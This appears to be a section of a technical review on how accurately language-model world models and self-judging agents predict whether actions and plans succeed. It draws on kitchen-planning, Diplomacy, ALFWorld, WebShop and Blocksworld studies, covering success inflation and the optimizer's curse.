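The paper does not report prediction accuracy separately for actions that failed, so its table contains no false success rate. In one of its examples, the agent wrongly predicted failure. Standing at an open microwave with an apple in its hand, it reasoned that heating the apple "won't work" because the apple was not inside, then tried anyway and succeeded. This version was trained on mismatched observations, so a bad prediction is unsurprising, but the reasoning would be sound in a real kitchen. ALFWorld limits how much an agent can carry more strictly than real life does, but it lets the agent heat food it is still holding. A model that relies on ordinary knowledge of kitchens could therefore predict success for actions that fail and failure for actions that succeed.

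### Failures in kitchen plans

The largest count of missed preconditions in a household setting comes from *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), which measures them in the actions that models propose. *SIMMER* uses a symbolic kitchen built from cooking instructions on wikiHow and Instructables. The kitchen has 77 actions, each with preconditions and effects as in formal planning, and 262 objects, each with fixed properties, states that can change, and a location. A chicken breast, for example, can be cut, is raw at first and starts out in the fridge. Lu and colleagues estimate that about 46,800 combinations of actions and objects make sense in this kitchen, compared with about 594 in ALFWorld.

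Six language models received 100 cooking tasks, which involve 27 actions on average. Each model had to write the complete sequence of actions without any feedback. A program then executed each plan step by step and checked it for two kinds of failure.

An immediate failure is an action whose preconditions do not hold, such as chopping a lettuce that is still in the fridge. A latent failure violates no precondition but leads to a bad outcome. For example, if an agent slices raw chicken and then cuts salad vegetables on the same unwashed cutting board, every action works but the salad is unsafe to eat. The program tracks contamination from object to object and checks the final state. Many latent failures are irreversible, as in this example, where no later action can make the salad safe.

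A world model would be right to predict that every step of the salad plan succeeds. The mistake would be either the model's, for leaving out an effect (the contaminated board), or the judge's, for accepting the finished salad. Only immediate failures correspond to missed preconditions, and Lu and colleagues sort these failures into four types.

| Type of immediate failure | Examples |
|---|---|
| Ignoring the agent's physical limits | Grabbing an egg while holding a bowl; slicing a lemon without picking up the knife |
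| Losing track of the state | Opening a refrigerator that is already open; pouring from an empty container |
| Using an object in an impossible way | Chopping a liquid; putting something inside an object that is not a container |
| Inventing an object or action | Using a product that the kitchen does not contain |

Physical limits were the most common cause, and the mix of types was similar for all six models.

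| Model | Plans with any failure | Plans with an immediate failure | Plans with a latent failure | Immediate failures per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87% | 74% | 56% | 1.75 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83% | 66% | 32% | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89% | 85% | 29% | 2.64 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99% | 99% | 46% | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99% | 96% | 48% | 4.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99% | 52% | 5.44 |

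Most plans failed even though most of their actions succeeded. If GPT-5.4's plans were about as long as the average task, roughly 7% of its actions violated a precondition, and fewer if its plans were longer. A world model that always predicted success would then be right about more than 90% of these actions. Some of the violations may share a cause, since an agent that hasn't picked up the knife will fail at every cut.

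Lu and colleagues prompted the models to predict the state changes before committing to each action, check for violated preconditions and hazards, and revise the action if they found any. They call this counterfactual foresight simulation, and it is the closest they came to asking the models whether a given action would work. Each model thus serves as its own world model while it writes the plan. With this prompt, immediate failures fell from 1.75 to 0.47 per plan for GPT-5.4 and from 2.64 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 4.6. For Llama they fell only from 5.44 to 4.38, and 99% of its plans still had at least one. Gemini had about half as many immediate failures in total, but more of its plans had at least one.

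When Lu and colleagues tested the parts of the prompt separately on GPT-5.4, state tracking alone cut immediate failures to 0.69 per plan, while safety checks alone barely reduced them. GPT-5.4 could evidently recognise most of the preconditions it had been violating once the prompt made it write down the facts they depended on. This fits Xie and colleagues' earlier observation that GPT-4 could state preconditions without applying them in its plans. The result is also mildly encouraging for world models, though only for strong ones. But Lu and colleagues did not grade the model's predictions, so the remaining failures could have come from false predictions of success or from skipped checks.

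Real feedback removed nearly all immediate failures. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.06 per plan when it worked one step at a time and received the updated state after each action. Its latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98 per plan, since the updates did not show them. A rollout inside a world model has no real feedback, so an immediate failure can go unnoticed there, just as a latent failure does in the real kitchen.

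### Acting without checking the state

The models in the kitchen study had to supply some of the rules from their own knowledge. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the requirements and effects of every action in plain English. Its 50 tasks cover five settings: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms with a two-handed robot, delivering packages, assigning traffic to servers and placing hospital patients in beds. A hidden formal model of the task determines whether each action applies. The shortest solutions range from 2 to 63 actions, and 35 of the 40 solvable tasks need fewer than 30.

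The study tests proposing in GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, chosen because they were not trained for long reasoning. All four are old by now, so the pattern of failures is more interesting than the failure rates, which are a poor guide to current models.

In one half of the study, each model wrote a complete plan without acting. Depending on the prompting method, 46% to 64% of the plans for solvable tasks contained an action whose preconditions did not hold, and such plans made up 89% of failed plans. Plans that could be carried out but missed the goal were much rarer. The models apparently failed to track which facts still held as the plan went on. Missing information about the rules cannot be the main explanation, because the models were given the rules.

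In the other half, the models acted step by step, and a single inapplicable action ended the attempt. The instructions warned the agents of this and advised them to query the current state when unsure, which they could do at any time without changing the state. Only 7.3% of their actions followed a fresh query, and in 58% of the attempts in which an agent acted at all, it never queried the state. Inapplicable actions ended about two thirds of the attempts at solvable tasks.

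The best result fell from 78% of solvable tasks when models wrote complete plans in advance to 40% when they acted one step at a time. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that the environment cannot explain the drop, because an agent could use four queries to read the same information as a model that plans in advance, write the same plan, and execute it within the allowed number of calls. They suggest that a likely cause is overconfident commitment, in which agents chose each action based on beliefs about the state that they seldom checked. They also point out that the lack of checking cannot fully explain the drop, because the models that planned in advance could not check anything and did better.

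One of the agent designs comes closer to testing prediction. Before each action, a second call to the same model reviewed the proposal and could reject it. The agent could execute only approved actions, yet 66% of attempts at solvable tasks still ended with an inapplicable action, compared with 67% without the reviewer. The reviewer had approved the failing action in every one of the 66%, which clearly shows leniency of some kind. This does not give a false success rate, because the researchers do not report how many failing actions the reviewer correctly rejected. The reviewer was not always lenient. Its rejections used up the agent's limited number of calls, and 15% of attempts ran out of calls, compared with 0.6% without the reviewer.

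Ten of the 50 tasks had no solution. In one delivery task, for example, the destination city had no truck. The models could declare a task unsolvable, but they did so in only 32 of 360 attempts (9%) at these ten tasks. Many of those 32 came from one easy task, in which neither of the robot's grippers could ever pick up a ball. In 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks, a model declared the task impossible only once.

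This is the most lopsided result in the study. A model asked for a plan may write one by default, without estimating whether it will work, so the 91% can't be read as a rate of false predictions of success. The practical result for an agent is much the same either way, since it gets no warning before it starts.

### Tests of prediction

The applicability task in ACPBench directly tests whether a model can predict if an action is possible in a given state. For the yes-or-no version, Kokel and colleagues sampled both applicable and inapplicable actions. A model that answers "yes" for an inapplicable action has missed a failure, so the share of inapplicable actions that get a "yes" would be its false success rate. ALFWorld is one of the benchmark's 13 settings.

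The progression task tests whether a model can identify which facts hold after a valid action. Its questions cover facts the action makes true, facts it makes false, and facts that stay true or stay false. A model could answer all of them correctly and still be unable to identify impossible actions.

Kokel and colleagues tested models from 2024. On multiple-choice questions across all seven tasks, GPT-4o averaged 78% and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, averaged 87%. Both did worst at checking whole plans, where they scored 53% and 63%. The averages count wrong approvals and wrong rejections together, so they can't be used to tell which were more common.

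The o1 models did much better than earlier ones on multiple-choice questions but showed no notable progress on yes-or-no questions, which hints at a general tendency either to approve actions or to reject them. Such a tendency does little harm on a multiple-choice question, which asks which of four actions applies, but much more when the model must judge one action alone. Other explanations are possible, and the overall scores are not enough to tell them apart. A brief search found no ACPBench scores for newer models, although some may exist.

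In 2024, Wang and colleagues tested whether language models could replace the program that runs a text game, using a dataset of 76,369 transitions. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), GPT-4 predicted 59.9% of the non-trivial transitions correctly, and its cumulative accuracy fell below 1% after ten steps. The second figure adds little to the first, because it follows from 59.9% accuracy per step if every step is non-trivial and errors are independent. *RLVR-World* (2025) reused the dataset and separated actions that changed the game's state from actions that did not. All the models it tested were more accurate on actions that changed nothing, whereas a model that always predicted a change would be less accurate on them. But actions that change nothing are not necessarily failures, and the models could predict their results correctly by copying the old state.

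*GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tests the newest models on a similar but much harder task. It uses 1,632 partial records of interactions with code, business software, games, mathematics and science tools, and dialogue systems. Each of the 20 models reads a record and the next action, then predicts the environment's response. The researchers obtained the real responses by executing the actions. GPT-6 Astra did best, predicting 50% of the responses correctly. In 155 of the items, the real response was an error or a refusal.

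On those 155 items, the models predicted success in 6.6% of their answers. This low figure is the closest any of these studies comes to a false success rate. On the other 1,477 items, where the action worked, the models predicted an error in 1.2% of their answers. The rate of wrong predictions was therefore about five times as high for failing actions as for working ones. But because working actions were much more common, the 20 models together made about 360 false predictions of failure and only about 200 false predictions of success. Success inflation over the whole benchmark was about −0.5 percentage points.

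Predicting an error is easier than predicting the right one, which is what the benchmark's pass rates require. They vary widely between models:

| Model | Correct when the action failed | Correct when the action worked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 45% |
| Grok 4.6 | 87% | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 19% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 77% | 20% |
| Qwen-AgentWorld (35B) | 30% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 22% | 13% |
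| Laguna S2.1 | 3% | 2% |

Qwen-AgentWorld, a world model that the Qwen Team trained to predict observations, did worse on failed actions than most general models. Saban and colleagues did not test the model it was built from, so it is unclear whether the training is responsible. A model can also be marked wrong without predicting success, if it names the wrong error, writes in an unusable format or refuses to answer.

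The pooled false success rate of 6.6% probably understates how often a world model would miss that an agent's hand is full in ALFWorld. Saban and colleagues produced 89 of the 155 failing actions by replacing the name of an existing item with a plausible name for one that did not exist. A model can predict these errors just by checking whether the name has appeared before. Detecting a full hand is harder, because the model must keep track of a pickup and check that no later action undid it. The pooled rate may also hide large differences between models, since the rates for individual models are not reported.

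Strong models do miss failures that depend on an earlier event. In one game, Qwen 3.8 Max predicted that the next attempt to craft an item would produce another one, but the game refused because previous turns had used up the quota, which had been set eleven turns before. Saban and colleagues also describe the opposite mistake. In a long record of business software, Grok 4.6 lost track of a number that changed 49 times and was never displayed. It applied all the approval rules correctly, but to the wrong number, and predicted that the system would deny a request. The system allowed it.

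## Predicted and actual success of whole plans

A world model that rarely predicts success for an action that fails can still greatly overestimate a plan's chance of success. A plan needs every step to work, so occasional errors on single steps compound. An agent also usually compares several plans and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of success, and that prediction is likely to be too high.

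### How small errors add up

Suppose a plan has ten steps, and each has a 5% chance of failing for a reason that the world model overlooks. The world model predicts that every step will work, so its predicted success for the plan is 100%. If the failures are independent, the actual figure is

$$P(\text{success}) = \prod_{t=1}^{10}(1-p_t) = 0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

where $p_t$ is the chance of an unforeseen failure at step $t$. With the same 5% per step, a 20-step plan succeeds 36% of the time. A plan of 27 steps, the average length of the cooking tasks in Lu and colleagues' kitchen, succeeds 25% of the time.

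Real failures tend to cluster in the same plans, which leaves more plans without any. GPT-5.4's kitchen plans had 1.75 immediate failures on average. If those failures had been spread at random, about 17% of the plans would have had none, but 26% did.

The calculation also assumes that every unforeseen failure makes the whole plan fail. In a real environment, the agent can often recover by reading the error and trying something else, but during a rollout the error never appears. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen et al., 2026) gives an example from ALFWorld in which an agent tried to set down a tissue box with a "put" command that the game does not support. A prompted world model predicted that the box was now in place. The agent went on to finish the task in the world model, but the same actions failed in the real game. A second world model, which had notes compiled from recorded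 games, correctly predicted that nothing would happen. The agent then checked its inventory, asked for help, found the valid "move" command and recovered.

This suggests that a world model could overestimate how often plans succeed even if it wrongly predicted the success and failure of actions equally often. When the model wrongly predicts that an action will fail, the agent looks for another way and may lose only a few steps, but it has no reason to revisit an action that the model wrongly predicts will succeed.

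### How choosing the best-looking plan inflates its prediction

Choosing the plan with the highest predicted success can lead to an overestimate of that plan's success even when the world model is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a decision analysis paper that predates language-model agents.

Let plan $i$ have a true chance of success $\mu_i$ and a predicted chance $\hat{V}_i = \mu_i + \varepsilon_i$, where the error $\varepsilon_i$ averages zero. The agent picks the plan $i^*$ with the highest prediction. Then

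$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{V}_{i^*}\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \hat{V}_i\big] \;\ge\; \max_i \mu_i \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mu_{i^*}\big]$$

The highest prediction is always at least as high as the prediction for the truly best plan, which averages $\max_i \mu_i$. The plan the agent picks cannot be better than that best plan. So on average the chosen plan does no better than predicted, and it usually does worse.

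The size of the gap is easiest to see when all the plans are equally good. Suppose every plan has a true chance of 0.50, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.10. The best-looking of 3 plans then has an average prediction of about 0.585. For the best of 10 it is about 0.654, and for the best of 30 about 0.70. Whichever plan the agent picks, it succeeds half the time. Smith and Winkler's own illustration has three options with a true value of zero and errors with a standard deviation of one, and the winner's estimate averages 0.85. (The figure of 0.585 is the same result on a smaller scale.)

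The inflation shrinks as the options differ more in value, since the best one is then more likely to have the highest estimate. In a correction to the paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) put the inflation at 0.54 standard deviations when neighbouring options are one standard deviation apart, and at 0.07 when they are three apart. Their original figure for the first case was 0.22, because of an error in their simulation.

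Choosing plans by predicted success is still reasonable. If the plans are equally good, the agent expects too much but does no worse, and if they differ, noisy predictions still do better than picking at random. The inflation also depends on the errors being different for each plan. If the world model leaves out the same locked door in every plan, all the predictions rise together and selection adds no further inflation. Candidate plans from one policy often share steps, so their errors are probably correlated. A correlation of 0.75 would halve the inflation in the example.

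The same problem arises outside planning. *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (2026) applies Smith and Winkler's analysis to agents that repeatedly rewrite a prompt or program and keep the version that scores best on a fixed set of tasks.

### The replay test

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how far off predictions for whole plans are by running each agent both in the real environment and inside the world model, which supplied the response to every action. The agent's success rate in the real environment is the direct success rate, and its success rate inside the world model is the predicted success rate. The researchers then executed the actions from the world model in the real environment. The share of these plans that worked is the replay success.

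Li and colleagues summarise the outcome as a consistency ratio:

$$\text{consistency ratio} = \frac{\text{replay success}}{\text{direct success}}$$

A ratio near 1 means that plans made inside the world model work about as often as the agent's direct attempts. The ratio doesn't measure overestimation, because its formula leaves out predicted success. Overestimation is predicted success minus replay success. Suppose an agent succeeds directly 60% of the time. If a world model predicts that 30% of plans will succeed, and 30% do succeed on replay, the ratio is a poor 0.5 but success isn't inflated. If it predicts 90% and only 57% succeed on replay, the ratio is much better, at 0.95, but success is inflated by 33 points.

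The ratio can be high even when direct attempts and replayed plans succeed on mostly different tasks. In *Beyond State Consistency*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested one of Li and colleagues' trained world models on WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent must buy a product that fits a description. The agent, Qwen3-8B, solved 29 of 200 tasks directly, and 24 of its plans worked on replay, for a ratio of 0.83. But only 10 tasks were solved both ways. Huang and colleagues therefore prefer a pairwise ratio, the share of directly solved tasks that replay also solves, which is 0.345 here.

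Replay is also a harsher test than most planners face, because the agent executes the whole plan without reading any real results. When the same agent used the same world model only to compare possible next actions and then acted in the real shop, its success rate rose from 14.5% without lookahead to 24.0%.

### Plans that worked in the model but not in the game

The largest test of predicted against actual success outside single-agent games uses Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe to capture supply centres. Players write their orders in secret and the orders take effect at the same time, so a player who orders an army into Munich does not know whether someone else is doing the same.

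In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the next board. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B on 20,000 examples from recorded human games, and prompted GPT-6-Luna and GPT-6-Sol without further training. In one condition, the world model received only the agent's own orders, which are all a real player has. In the other, it also received everyone else's orders.

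The agent was DipNet, a program that learned to play by imitating people and is not a language model. Copies of DipNet played the six opponents. Each game began from one of 500 starting boards and ran for ten phases (rounds of moving, retreating or adjusting forces). The agent succeeded if it finished with at least as many supply centres as it started with. When it played directly in the game engine, it succeeded 65.0% of the time.

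| World model | Orders given | Predicted success | Replay success | Success inflation | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Agent's only | 82.8% | 41.2% | +41.6 points | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-8B | Agent's only | 82.8% | 42.2% | +40.6 points | 0.65 |
| GPT-6-Luna | Agent's only | 61.0% | 38.0% | +23.0 points | 0.58 |
| GPT-6-Sol | Agent's only | 83.6% | 39.8% | +43.8 points | 0.61 |
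| Qwen3-1.7B | All players' | 55.8% | 50.8% | +5.0 points | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-8B | All players' | 55.6% | 50.6% | +5.0 points | 0.78 |
| GPT-6-Luna | All players' | 18.2% | 34.2% | −16.0 points | 0.53 |
| GPT-6-Sol | All players' | 41.0% | 41.4% | −0.4 points | 0.64 |

Given only the agent's orders, all four models overestimated success, three of them by more than 40 percentage points. Selection among plans cannot explain this, because DipNet always played its single preferred set of orders without comparing plans. Ni and colleagues also found overestimation with a second agent, a version of DipNet trained by reinforcement learning. Qwen3-1.7B predicted 85.2% success for it, compared with 46.4% on replay.

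The overestimates mostly disappeared when the models had all players' orders. GPT-6-Luna underestimated success by 16 points, at least partly because a game counted as a failure if the world model produced an unreadable or impossible board, which GPT-6-Luna often did before the ten phases were over. The same rule applied when the models had only the agent's orders. Because it can only lower predicted success, it cannot have caused the overestimates and may have made them smaller. It may also have lowered GPT-6-Sol's predicted success, in which case that model's error of only −0.4 points is partly luck.

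A world model can accumulate many errors without greatly overestimating success. In a separate test of five-step rollouts with all players' orders, Qwen3-8B predicted the fifth board exactly in 68.8% of cases from the true fourth board, but in only 13.2% from its own predictions. Yet its success inflation over ten phases was only 5 points. Most of the boards it predicted from its own predictions contained an error, but the errors did not strongly favour the agent. The calculation with ten steps at 5% each gives such a large overestimate because every error in it is a missed failure.

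### What happens when the opponents re-plan

Taken at face value, the first row of the table means that half of the plans that succeeded in Qwen3-1.7B's predictions would fail in the real game. Replay in Diplomacy complicates this reading because, unlike in a game about soap bottles, the agent has opponents. They look at the real board and choose new orders, while the agent repeats the ones it gave inside the world model. Once the real game departs from the predicted one, the agent's orders may no longer fit the board. For example, an order to move an army out of Burgundy is void if the army never got there.

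Direct play helps to separate the two parts of the gap. The opponents and the game engine are deterministic, so with a perfect world model the predicted, replay and direct success rates would all be 65.0%. Qwen3-1.7B's predicted success was 17.8 points above that because the game inside the world model was easier than the real one. Its replay success was 23.8 points below because the agent kept following a fixed plan after the real game had diverged from the predicted one. An agent could avoid much of that loss by looking at the real board after every phase.

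GPT-6-Luna's predicted success with only the agent's orders was 61.0%, slightly below direct play, so all of its 23-point inflation comes from the poor results on replay. GPT-6-Sol, unlike GPT-6-Luna, resembles the Qwen models, with predicted success 18.6 points above direct play and replay success 25.2 points below it.

The relevant comparison depends on how the agent uses the prediction. If the agent commits to all ten phases in advance, 41.6 points is the right figure for Qwen3-1.7B. If it uses the prediction to estimate how well it will do while adapting as it goes, 17.8 points is closer.

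In a second experiment, Ni and colleagues ran DipNet from 2,000 other starting boards, both in the engine and in a version of Qwen3-1.7B trained on 320,000 examples, which received only the agent's orders. This world model classified 72.5% of its simulated games as successful, compared with 62.9% of the games in the engine. The experiment didn't use replay, so opponents re-planning on a different board cannot explain the gap of nearly 10 points. The gap is smaller than the earlier 17.8 points, perhaps because the model had sixteen times as much training data, but the starting boards and DipNet's settings also differed.

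### More candidates, higher predictions

Ni and colleagues also tested using the world model to select orders. At each movement phase, the agent generated several sets of orders, the world model predicted the board after each, and the agent played the set whose predicted board scored highest. The score depended mainly on how many supply centres the agent would own if the predicted positions held.

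When the world model received the opponents' actual orders, the agent captured more centres as it chose from more candidates. With ten candidates, an agent using the version trained on 320,000 examples did nearly as well as one that scored every candidate in the real engine. When the same version received only the agent's orders, it gave almost no benefit.

The researchers then raised the number of candidates to as many as 32 and compared the model's predicted gain for the chosen orders with the agent's actual gain. In the condition with only the agent's orders, predicted gain kept rising with more candidates, but actual gain did not.

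Smith and Winkler's analysis predicts this pattern, which resembles the extreme case in which all options are equally good. If the predictions had carried much information about which orders were better, realised gain would have risen too, though by less than predicted. Instead it stayed flat, which suggests the agent was mostly choosing orders whose value the model had overestimated by chance. The theory assumes that errors average zero, but here they may not have. If the world model made the game too easy, its predictions would be too high even before selection, and choosing the highest ones would increase the overestimate.

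### Text games and an online shop

Li and colleagues' results are far more favourable. They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on games that GPT-4o had played, including games it failed. They used 40,000 games each for ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and TextWorld, which generates text adventures, and 70,000 for WebShop. The world model predicted both the next observation and whether the task was complete, so mistakes about completion also affect predicted success.

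Seven language models then served as agents. The table gives their average results with the Qwen-based world model.

| Environment | Direct success | Predicted success | Replay success | Success inflation | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% | −1.0 points | 0.96 |
| ScienceWorld | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% | +1.0 points | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% | +8.3 points | 0.92 |
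| WebShop | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% | +1.7 points | 0.67 |

In the three text games, the consistency ratio was above 90%, and in two of them predicted and replay success were almost equal. The ALFWorld result is unsurprising because the model reproduced the game's next response exactly 99.87% of the time. At that rate, 96% of 30-step rollouts would contain no errors. The best prompted model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with three examples, reproduced the next response exactly 77% of the time.

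The WebShop ratio was lower, at 0.67 for the Qwen-based model and 0.76 for the Llama-based one. Li and colleagues attribute this to search results, which are too varied for the model to predict. When they started the rollouts from real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o's plans rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. Predicted success exceeded replay success by less than 2 points, so the low ratio is not a sign of overestimation. The plans succeeded less often than the agents' direct attempts, both in the world model and on replay.

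The averages do conceal errors that cancel out. In ScienceWorld, the world model overestimated the success of GPT-4-turbo's plans by 13 points and underestimated that of Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 12. The Llama-based model leaned more consistently towards success, with an average inflation of 0.5 points in ALFWorld, 3 in WebShop, 6 in ScienceWorld and 9 in TextWorld. (The ScienceWorld figure uses the mean of the seven replay results, which is 40.5%. The paper prints 30.5%.)

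The consistency ratio can be a misleading guide to whether a world model overestimates success, as one of Li and colleagues' side experiments shows. They trained one ScienceWorld model on 4,000 games by GPT-4o alone and another on 1,000 games by each of four agents, then tested both with four agents whose games were in neither set. The mixed data raised the average consistency ratio from 0.83 to 0.91. Replay success barely changed, from 33.3% to 33.7%, but predicted success rose from 25.9% to 43.5%. The model trained only on GPT-4o's games therefore underestimated success by about 7 points, while the model trained on mixed data overestimated it by about 10.

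### What separates the two results

The most obvious difference is how much information the world model receives. For ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, Li and colleagues gave it a full description of the starting state, including the contents of closed cabinets that the agent could not see. Nobody else acts in these games, so the starting state, the rules and the agent's actions determine nearly everything that happens. In Diplomacy, the outcome also depends on six other players. Ni and colleagues' two conditions are the best evidence that this information matters, because they kept the agent, the opponents and the starting boards the same. Adding the other players' orders cut the fine-tuned models' inflation from about 41 points to 5.

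Missing information does not always make a world model's predictions optimistic. WebShop's search results are as hidden from the world model as the opponents' orders are in Diplomacy, and the consistency ratios are similar, at 0.67 and 0.63. Yet inflation was about 2 points in WebShop and 42 in Diplomacy. In WebShop, predicted success was below direct success, so the simulated shop was if anything harder than the real one, while in Diplomacy most of the models simulated opponents who were too easy to beat. Huang and colleagues found similarly low inflation for the same Qwen-based WebShop model, at 1.5 to 4.5 points across four agents. However, their Llama-based version predicted 27.5% success for Qwen3-8B's plans when only 12.0% worked on replay.

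Training on the environment explains another part of the contrast. Long and colleagues ran the replay test with a prompted model that had no such training and no notes from past games. In ALFWorld its predicted success was 97% and its replay success 3%, on tasks that the agent solved directly 93% of the time. In ScienceWorld its predicted success was 92.5% and its replay success 45%. A single repeated mistake could account for most of the gap in ALFWorld. Most tasks there end with placing an object somewhere, so nearly every plan would fail if the world model accepted an unsupported "put" command. Long and colleagues do not count how many plans failed this way. With notes from 40 successful games and a record of the current state, predicted success in ALFWorld was 88% and replay success was 85%.

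Training on game records taught Ni and colleagues' models the rules of Diplomacy quite well. But when given only the agent's orders, they overestimated success about as much as GPT-6-Sol, which was not trained on those records.

The agent's skill also matters, which makes the ratios above 90% harder to interpret. Most of the TextWorld inflation in Li and colleagues' test came from two of the seven agents. Both had a predicted success rate of 100%, but on replay GPT-4o-mini succeeded 69% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 76%. Li and colleagues suggest that weaker agents take actions that GPT-4o seldom took in the training games, so the world model had few examples of them. Huang and colleagues found an even larger gap with the same world model. All of Qwen3-32B's plans succeeded inside it, but only 49% did on replay, although the agent solved 97% of the tasks directly.

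Huang and colleagues then tested a very weak agent, Qwen3-0.6B, which solved none of the 200 TextWorld tasks in the real game. It solved 85 of them in the world model, a false success rate of 42.5% for whole attempts. GPT-5 solved all 200 in both, so its results can't show whether the world model turns failed attempts into successes.

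## How models judge their own plans and plans from other sources

Many planning agents use the same language model to write a plan and to judge it. A judge that accepts too many invalid plans makes any agent overconfident. If a model is also more lenient towards its own plans, tests on plans from other sources will overstate how well it judges when used in an agent, where it mostly judges its own.

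The most direct evidence about plans comes from two studies of GPT-4, published in 2023 and 2024. GPT-4 is out of date, so its error rates matter less than how the studies made the comparison, which is easy to get wrong.

### GPT-4 in a loop with itself

Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, tested GPT-4 on 100 problems from Blocksworld, a block-stacking task. They prompted GPT-4 for a plan, then gave it the rules, the problem and the plan in a separate prompt and had it judge whether the plan was valid. If GPT-4 rejected the plan, they included its criticism in the next request for a plan. They repeated this until GPT-4 accepted a plan or had made 15 attempts. They then checked every final plan with VAL, a sound verifier (a program that never accepts an invalid plan).

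Of the 100 final plans, 55 were valid. GPT-4 accepted 54 of these, but it also accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans, a false success rate of 84%. Overall, it accepted 92% of the plans when only 55% were valid, so its success inflation was 37 points.

Anyone using the loop's output would face these numbers, but they greatly overstate how often GPT-4 accepts an invalid plan, because the loop stopped as soon as GPT-4 accepted a plan. When GPT-4 correctly rejected an invalid plan, the loop replaced that plan and usually left it out of the count. Suppose a judge accepts 20% of invalid plans and the policy never writes a valid one. The chance that the judge accepts at least one plan in 15 attempts is $1 - 0.8^{15} \approx 0.96$, so the final plans would have a false success rate of about 96%.

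The average number of attempts gives a rough range for GPT-4's true rate of accepting invalid plans. The loop took 3.48 attempts per problem, or about 348 plans, and GPT-4 rejected about 256 of them. Eight of those were final plans. Valmeekam and colleagues do not report how many of the other 248 were valid. If none were, GPT-4 accepted 38 of 293 invalid plans, or 13%, and if all were, the rate is still 84%. GPT-4 solved only 40 of the 100 problems when it had a single attempt, so most of the rejected plans were probably invalid and the true rate was probably much closer to 13%.

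An agent that generates several plans and keeps the one with the highest score tends to pick plans that its judge scored too high, an effect similar to the optimizer's curse.

### GPT-4 on its own and supplied plans

The loop included only GPT-4's own plans, so its results could not show whether GPT-4 was more lenient towards them than towards others. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) made this comparison in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*. For each of 100 Blocksworld problems, GPT-4 judged one of its own plans and four supplied plans: a valid one, one with an impossible action, one that could be carried out but missed the goal, and a random one. VAL again provided the correct answers.

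| Type of plan | GPT-4's own plans accepted | Supplied plans accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 53 of 55 (96%) | 78 of 100 (78%) |
| Contains an impossible action | 15 of 40 (38%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Misses the goal | 2 of 5 (40%) | 2 of 100 (2%) |
| Random | None tested | 0 of 100 (0%) |
| All invalid plans | 17 of 45 (38%) | 32 of 300 (11%) |

In the bottom row, GPT-4 accepted its own invalid plans more than three times as often as supplied ones, mostly because the two sets contained different mixes of errors. Nearly all of GPT-4's own invalid plans contained an impossible action, the error it also missed most often in supplied plans. Two thirds of the supplied invalid plans were random or missed the goal, and GPT-4 rejected almost all of those. If the supplied invalid plans had contained the same mix of errors as GPT-4's own, it would have accepted about 27% of them instead of 11%.

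For plans with an impossible action, the figures are 38% and 30%, a difference that chance could easily produce in samples this small. The other like-for-like comparison, for plans that missed the goal, includes only five of GPT-4's own plans.

GPT-4 also accepted a larger share of its own valid plans than of the supplied valid plans, and this gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Differences in the problems, rather than favouritism, could explain it. GPT-4's own valid plans came only from problems it could solve, while the supplied valid plans covered all 100 problems. The problems it didn't solve were probably harder and needed longer plans, which give a judge more chances to raise a false objection.

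GPT-4's own plans may also have come from a loop like the one described earlier. Of these plans, 55 were valid and 45 were invalid, the same split as the loop's final plans in both papers. Single attempts produced 40 valid and 60 invalid plans. If the plans did come from such a loop, GPT-4 had already accepted most of them once.

The published numbers are also inconsistent. The breakdown in the table adds up to 49 accepted plans out of 345 invalid ones, but the main results give 64, and the accuracy reported there, 71.8%, fits neither count. If the 15 missing acceptances were all GPT-4's own plans with an impossible action, GPT-4 would have accepted 75% of its own plans of that type and 30% of the supplied ones. If they were all supplied plans of that type, it would have accepted 38% of its own and 45% of the supplied ones. The study therefore can't settle, even for GPT-4, whether models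 judge their own plans more leniently.

GPT-4 also rejected many faulty plans for the wrong reason. It rejected 98 of the 100 supplied plans that missed the goal, but identified the missed goal as the fault in only 12. Of its own plans, 40 contained an impossible action. It rejected 25 of these, but never correctly explained which action failed and why. Its low false success rate on supplied plans is therefore partly due to unfounded objections, which probably also explain some of its 22 rejections of valid plans.

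Stechly and colleagues disguised Blocksworld by giving its actions and facts unrelated names without changing the rules, and GPT-4 then rejected nearly every plan. It rejected 395 of the 397 invalid plans, but also 100 of the 103 valid ones, including all three that it had written itself. On a graph-colouring task, in which connected points must have different colours, it rejected 113 of 118 correct answers. Having GPT-4 judge its own answers in a loop cut the share of these problems it solved from 16% to 2%.

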